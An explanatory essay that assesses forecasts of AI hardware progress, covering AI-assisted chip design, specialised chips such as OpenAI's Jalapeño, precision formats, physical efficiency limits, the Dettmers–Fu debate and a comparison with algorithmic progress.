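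Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to cut the whole chip design cycle from about 18 months to weeks. Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate the full process, has raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion. At Google, its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, created AlphaChip, which places large blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google has used AlphaChip for several TPU generations, but that doesn't prove it is better than the alternatives. In 2025 a team led by Andrew Kahng found that an older method, simulated annealing, matched or beat it on public tests with less computation.

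Language models were weak at writing chip logic until recently. In 2025 Mark Ren of NVIDIA reported success rates of 10 to 40 per cent on a test close to real production work. Those figures are probably out of date, because *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, covers the design of a whole processor core from a written specification. It also describes work with AMD on AMD's hardware.

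Even if Dean is right, design is only part of the delay. If OpenAI had designed Jalapeño in a single day, the chip would still have needed about 13 months to reach its first data centre and two years to reach high volume. GPUs improve by a factor of 1.4 in 13 months and 1.85 in two years. AI could shorten testing as well, but it will take longer to speed up manufacturing, memory supply and data centre construction.

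AI may also speed up architecture change. It helps researchers write code and run experiments, and it reduces the work of moving a new architecture onto existing chips, as Codex did with DeepSeek R1. If AI halved the time from design to deployment, from three years to 18 months, but also doubled the rate of architecture change, from 30 to 60 per cent a year, the chance that the architecture survives until launch would still be 41 per cent, because it depends on the rate multiplied by the time. The chip's expected useful life after launch would fall from 2.3 years to 1.5. Chip design would have to speed up considerably more than architecture research for architecture-specific chips to benefit.

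Programmable chips benefit in either case. They can remain useful after an architecture change if someone writes new software, and AI makes that cheaper. For selected parts of gpt-oss, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast on Jalapeño as code by human experts. If software accounts for half the cost of a $1 billion project and AI halves the software cost, the phase-specific chip in the earlier example pays off after replacing 91,000 GPUs instead of 121,000. Cheaper software also weakens one of NVIDIA's main advantages, the large body of code that runs only on its GPUs. AI may therefore lead to a greater variety of programmable chips before it makes fixed ones worthwhile.

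### Companies that build both models and chips

A company that designs its own models can reduce the risk in several ways. Its chip architects know what the next models will need, and its researchers can adapt those models to the chip. It is also its own customer, so it can plan on a large number of units before the design begins. When a new model outgrows the chip, the company can move older models onto it. TechInsights expects OpenAI to mix hardware, running new or popular models on Jalapeño where it is cheaper and existing services on other chips.

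The saving per unit can also be larger. A start-up must charge enough to recover its development cost and make a profit, while OpenAI keeps the whole difference between the cost of a Jalapeño and the price of a GPU. Even a chip no better than NVIDIA's strengthens its owner's position in negotiations with NVIDIA. Google and Amazon already run large chip programmes, and Microsoft has its own designs. Axios reports that Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking to start designing chips in-house.

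None of this guarantees a good chip. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on AI chips for much longer than OpenAI without establishing successful programmes. An architecture-specific chip is also risky even for a company that knows its next model, because the chip has to run the models of the following four years, which the company's researchers haven't designed yet.

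## What forecasts assume about hardware specialisation

Forecasts of computing power often cover a longer period than any chip project, and forecasters have treated specialisation very differently. Ajeya Cotra counted it as a separate gain in 2020. Epoch AI left it out of its model of GPUs, and the computing forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, included a gain of a few per cent. By late 2026 enough hardware had shipped to check all three assumptions.

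### Cotra's factor of six

In her report on AI timelines, Cotra assumed that the amount of computing a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* breaks down how Cotra thought a 144-fold gain might come about in roughly the first 20 years.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
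| Chip design for deep learning, such as lower precision and faster links | 6 |
| Development costs spread over longer production | 2 |
| Purchase price spread over more years of use | 2 |
| Economies of scale, further specialisation and optimisation | 2 |

Most of Cotra's factor of six seems to have arrived within six years. In 2020 developers trained mainly in 16 bits. NVIDIA's four-bit recipe runs a model's linear layers about 2.8 times as fast as BF16, even with some of them left in higher precision. Li's figures for inference capacity imply another factor of 1.8 from memory and communication, which brings the total to about five. The second factor applies only to inference, so chip designers may have more of the gain left to find in training.

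Cotra's overall rate has held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, finds that she came close on both the price of computing and the amount companies would spend. Her rate, a doubling every 2.5 years, is growth of 32 per cent a year, and Rahman found that chips' speed at a constant 16 bits grew by 36 per cent a year. But Cotra's figure was meant to include the benefit of lower precision, which Rahman's excludes. Her forecast would have been too cautious if prices per chip had stayed level, but they rose, which is probably part of the reason her total still looks right.

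### A model of GPUs without tensor cores

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* derives a ceiling on GPU speed from the limits of transistors. In its data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, transistor size and the number of processing cores explain almost all of the growth in speed. In the model, transistors stop shrinking at about 0.7 nanometres. GPUs can still improve after that by dividing their transistors among more cores, until each core has the minimum it needs to work. The median dates for these two limits are 2030 and 2033, and GPUs end up at between 0.1 and 1 petaflops.

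The forecast speeds are for ordinary FP32 arithmetic without tensor cores, so they are a poor guide to AI hardware. Rubin reaches 35 petaflops in four-bit arithmetic, 35 times the top of the forecast range.

A forecaster could try to correct for this by assuming a fixed ratio between low-precision and FP32 speed. The H100 is about 30 times as fast in eight bits as in FP32, so a four-bit mode would be about 60 times as fast as FP32. Multiplying the model's ceiling by 60 gives 6 to 60 petaflops, and Rubin already exceeds half the upper figure. Either GPUs have less than a doubling left, or the ratio isn't fixed. A changing ratio is much more likely, since designers can give tensor cores a larger share of each chip, and NVIDIA now puts two dies in each GPU.

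Epoch AI lists other gaps in the model. It leaves out three-dimensional stacking of circuits, and it assumes that cores can't use fewer transistors than they have historically. The model is still useful as a warning that if transistors stop shrinking around 2030, designers will have to find the remaining gains in larger packages and better use of the same silicon.

### The AI 2027 forecast and inference chips

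*Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, April 2025) projected the world's supply of AI computing to the end of 2027. Dean extended Epoch AI's historical trend, in which chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per unit of area each year, and assumed that factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area each year. Together, these make supply grow about 2.25 times a year. Li's measure of the world's eight-bit capacity grew somewhat faster, by 2.6 times in a year.

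Dean projected that Rubin would reach 6 petaflops in 16 bits, 2.4 times as much as Blackwell. Dean attributed a factor of 1.7 to TSMC's newer manufacturing process, 1.2 to larger dies and only 1.1 to everything else. The real chip was 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in both eight and four bits. If Dean was right about the manufacturing process, then design and extra area together contributed about a factor of two.

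The gain in 16 bits was probably smaller. The newer process fits about 1.4 times as many transistors into the same area, and better energy efficiency may allow a clock speed about 1.4 times as high. Together these give a factor of about two. So Dean's projection may have been too high for 16 bits, though it was too low for the formats that developers increasingly use. NVIDIA seems to have achieved much of Rubin's gain by favouring short formats, which is a kind of specialisation.

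Dean expected specialised inference chips to raise the average performance per area of the chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's, a gain of 9 per cent. Dean also sketched a chip that a leading AI company might design for itself by then. It would have 60 times the H100's die area, the arithmetic speed of 100 H100s and 720 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, as much as 200 H100s.

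OpenAI's Jalapeño is a much smaller chip with a similar balance of bandwidth and arithmetic. Forty-seven of them would provide the same 720 terabytes a second and as much eight-bit arithmetic as 80 H100s, but only 10 terabytes of memory, not the 18 Dean expected. Dean's timing was also good, since most of OpenAI's chips are due by late 2027.

The 9 per cent figure looks too small for inference, even if it proves right for arithmetic. Li's additional factor of 1.8 came mostly from programmable GPUs with better memory and links. Dean's main measure leaves out those improvements because it tracks only arithmetic, though Dean uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI agents a company could run.

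### What counts as one operation

Dean gives the same training budget as 2 × 10²⁸ operations in 16 bits or 4 × 10²⁸ in eight. Both figures are correct, but comparing one forecast's 16-bit operations with another's eight-bit operations introduces a factor of two that comes only from the difference in precision.

US export controls avoid this problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. The next table shows the TPP of four chips, calculated from their speeds without sparsity.

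| Chip | Score in 16 bits | Score in 8 bits | Score in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | – |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Rubin | – | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| Jalapeño | – | 26,800 | 53,600 |

The score stays the same when halving the bits doubles the speed, so a chip can't raise its score just by adding a shorter format. Jalapeño is an exception because its four-bit mode is unusually fast.

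The rule undervalues lower precision because it counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one. QuEST found that a four-bit model keeps about 70 per cent of its effective weights. On that estimate, a chip that moves from 16 bits to four does 2.8 times as much useful work with the same TPP.

The choice of measure greatly affects long forecasts. The table below compares one V100 from 2017 with one Rubin GPU, then extends each growth rate for another ten years.

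| Measure | Growth, 2017–2026 | Growth per year | Next ten years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in the shortest format | 280× | 87% | 520× |
| Operations weighted by QuEST's effective share | 200× | 80% | 350× |
| Operations times bits | 70× | 60% | 110× |

The first row is the most misleading, because extending it for ten years means assuming that precision falls by another factor of 4.7, from four bits to less than one. The other rows are also misleading, because part of the growth came from putting more silicon in each GPU and charging more for it.

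None of these measures includes memory. Taalas's HC1 performs about 272 trillion operations a second for one user, with weights of at most six bits. Multiplying 272 by six gives a score of about 1,600, a tenth of the H100's, although the chip produces tokens for that user nearly ten times as fast as a B200. Its peak score may be higher if it can process several users' tokens at once. One US threshold in 2026 paired a TPP of 21,000 with a limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second on DRAM bandwidth. The bandwidth limit helps account for memory in GPUs, but a chip that keeps its weights in SRAM can have no DRAM bandwidth at all.

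Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index takes memory into account, but a chip's score will change as models and their typical tasks change.

### How far physics allows chips to improve

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives two ceilings on how many operations chips could perform per joule. Chips of the present kind could improve about 200-fold, and chips that approached a basic physical limit could improve about a millionfold.

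The 200-fold estimate comes from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, whose authors, Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, added up the energy of switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, Q is the energy each switch uses, C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire per transistor, and V is the voltage. They estimated how low each quantity could go and calculated a limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, give or take about a factor of five.

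Specialisation affects the estimate through N. The lowest value of N is 30, because a bare four-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time. The highest is 3,000, which allows for control circuits and other overhead. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, the chip uses ten times as many for this as a bare 16-bit multiplier needs. A designer couldn't remove all of the excess, because a useful chip also needs accumulators and on-chip memory. The estimate is therefore generous, and it also leaves out the energy of fetching data from DRAM.

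The figure of 200 depends on the paper's assumption that energy per operation falls with the square of the number of bits, so that one 16-bit operation counts as 16 four-bit ones. On that basis the H100 is 207 times below the limit. Real chips have gained only about a factor of four from moving from 16 bits to four. Jalapeño, at its rated power, performs about 1.9 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, which is still 245 times below the limit four years after the H100. At Rahman's rate of 40 per cent a year, chips would reach the limit in about 16 years, or between 12 and 21 years given the factor-of-five uncertainty. The limit could therefore start to matter towards the end of a fifteen-year forecast, though probably not before the late 2030s.

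This ceiling doesn't apply to all designs, because the paper considers only processors that keep memory and logic separate. The HC1, which multiplies each weight where it is stored, is arguably an exception.

The larger ceiling is based on Landauer's principle, by which erasing a bit of information always releases at least a certain amount of heat. At room temperature, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. An eight-bit operation takes in two eight-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses at least eight bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10¹³, which is 6.5 orders of magnitude lower.

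With four-bit numbers, an operation would lose about five bits instead of ten, and the ceiling would double to 6 × 10¹⁹. That adds only 0.3 to the 6.5 orders of magnitude. Since current chips also roughly double their speed when they switch from eight bits to four, the distance that remains hardly changes. This ceiling is so far away that it doesn't constrain a forecast of 15 years, whichever format the forecaster chooses. (Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond it.)

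### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Some researchers think engineering limits will stop progress long before physical limits do. Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that "GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully". He is known for his research on quantisation, so his view of number formats has some credibility.

He holds that GPUs' performance for their cost peaked around 2018 and that NVIDIA has since relied on features it can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, HBM, circuits that copy data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and, finally, 4-bit arithmetic. His research identified the best formats and block sizes for running models, and chipmakers have already adopted them. Any further change, he says, trades memory use against speed. Arranging whole racks better can still bring gains, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

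Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for moving data across a chip, so memory takes up a growing share of the chip. Dettmers thinks that the transformer already balances local computation against collecting distant information about as well as physics allows, and that changes to attention therefore improve it very little.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at Together AI, published a reply a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu argues that developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often reach only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak speed, and inference often reaches less than 10 per cent. Fu expects large gains from better software and four-bit training. He also points out that today's models were trained on older chips, so they are weak evidence of what the newest clusters can do.

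The hardware of 2026 contradicts Dettmers's main claim. Rubin's gain over Blackwell came from neither a shorter format nor the first use of tensor cores. Rubin is also an improvement over the H100 after a rough adjustment for cost. Dean puts the cost of owning an H100 at $40,000 and projects $100,000 for a larger version of Rubin. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast as the H100 at equal precision, so even at the higher price it would do 3.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar. This is a gain of 37 per cent a year over four years, almost exactly the old trend.

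His claim about number formats is better supported, since arithmetic below four bits has brought no useful gain so far. He may also be right about racks. Rubin's still have 72 GPUs, like Blackwell's, as one would expect if such gains were running out.

He was too pessimistic about attention. The memory traffic he regards as the basic obstacle turned out to depend heavily on the model, as DeepSeek's shrinking caches show.

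Fu's predictions about software did well. NVIDIA has since pretrained very large models at four-bit precision, and AI-written code has run faster than human experts' code on Jalapeño. Training does have spare capacity. Google trained PaLM at more than half of its chips' peak speed, so a developer running at 20 per cent might get a one-time speedup of two or three times.

For inference, low use of the multipliers is a less reliable sign of waste. In the earlier example of a B200 serving 100 users, the chip uses less than 8 per cent of its arithmetic capacity because it is waiting for memory, and rewriting the software would not change that as long as the caches stay the same size. A chip with half as many multipliers would produce the same number of tokens at twice the utilisation.

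The two arguments also overlap. Suppose a training run spends 40 per cent of its time on matrix multiplication at full speed and the rest on other steps. If four-bit arithmetic makes the multiplication four times as fast, the run takes 70 per cent as long as before, and utilisation falls from 40 per cent to 14 per cent. The unused capacity that Fu wants to recover therefore partly results from the one-off features on Dettmers's list, and a forecaster who counts both in full will count some of the gain twice.

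By January 2026, the two were also discussing a future with many kinds of hardware and architectures beyond the classic transformer, in their debate on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). Varied hardware and such architectures have since become more common.

### A forecast by parts

These disagreements are easier to handle if a forecast separates the steady trend from one-time gains. The table below estimates useful work per dollar of hardware, relative to the best chips of late 2026. The figures for each part are judgements based on the evidence so far, and the low and high cases are plausible extremes, not the ends of a measured probability range.

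| | Training, low | Training, high | Inference, low | Inference, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend per year | 20% | 36% | 20% | 36% |
| Remaining precision gain | 1× | 2× | 1× | 1.5× |
| Specialisation gain | 1× | 1.3× | 1.2× | 3× |
| Total after 5 years | 2.5× | 12× | 3× | 21× |
| Total after 10 years | 6× | 56× | 7× | 97× |
| Total after 15 years | 15× | 260× | 18× | 450× |

The high trend continues the growth in speed at constant precision. The low trend assumes that progress slows as transistors stop shrinking. For inference, the low trend also matches the long-run growth of memory bandwidth, which doubled about every four years. Bandwidth has grown faster lately. A Rubin GPU has 6.6 times the bandwidth of an H100. At Dean's prices, that is about 2.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar, or growth of 27 per cent a year.

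In training, the remaining gain from lower precision comes from moving from eight bits to four. This would give a twofold gain if developers can eventually run nearly everything in four bits, but no gain if the leading developers have already switched or decide against it. In inference, many models already store their weights in four bits. Moving to one bit would fit about 1.5 times as many effective weights into the same memory.

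The specialisation gain counts only improvement beyond the trend, since the trend already includes some of the benefit of designing chips for AI. For training, 1.3 is slightly more than the gain from removing all instruction overhead. For inference, the low case is the bottom of *SPAD*'s range for separate prefill and decode chips. The high case assumes that operators also find wide uses for on-chip memory or hard-wired weights.

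Some published figures are much higher. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* says specialised language-model chips are 4 to 20 times as energy-efficient as general processors. But it counts CPUs as general processors, and its examples include Etched's Sohu, whose figures were only projections. By published figures, Taalas's advantage over a GPU serving many users is about two- or threefold, so the high case stops at three. Even the high case requires the chips to sell well enough to repay their development cost.

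The one-off gains multiply to at most 2.6 for training and 4.5 for inference. That equals about three years of the steady trend for training and five for inference, if the trend runs at 36 per cent a year. Over a five-year forecast, these gains matter more than whether the trend runs at 20 or 36 per cent, which changes the total by less than a factor of two. Over 15 years the trend matters more, because the same difference grows to a factor of 6.5.

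The high cases at 15 years are very optimistic. If energy efficiency improved as fast as work per dollar, the trend and the specialisation gain for training would together bring chips within a factor of two of the central estimate for the 200-fold ceiling. Better software and smaller caches could add to any of the totals, but neither is a property of the chip. The table also doesn't cover how many chips companies will buy. At Dean's growth rate of 1.65 times a year, chip production alone would raise total computing power 12-fold in five years, although Dean expects growth to slow after 2027.

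### Hardware gains compared with better algorithms

Cotra's largest error was about algorithms, not chips. She expected better algorithms to make each operation about 30 per cent more productive each year, but Astral Codex Ten puts the actual increase at 200 per cent, or a factor of three. Over five years the two rates differ by a factor of 65, so leaving out her entire factor of six for chip design would have mattered much less. She had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had studied least.

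Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since described a similar pattern inside the company, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing went into them. Such overestimates lead outsiders to credit computing with some of the improvement that came from better algorithms.

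Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year, but this is for the computing needed to match a capability that some model already has, which may fall faster than the computing needed to reach a new one. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to algorithms.

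Even the lower rates limit how much hardware specialisation can change a forecast of AI capabilities. If algorithms improve three- to sixfold a year, the table's largest one-off gain for training, 2.6-fold, equals six to ten months of algorithmic progress. The 4.5-fold gain for inference equals ten to 16 months.

This comparison somewhat understates the value of better chips, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cheaper inference also lets a company run more AI agents on that research.
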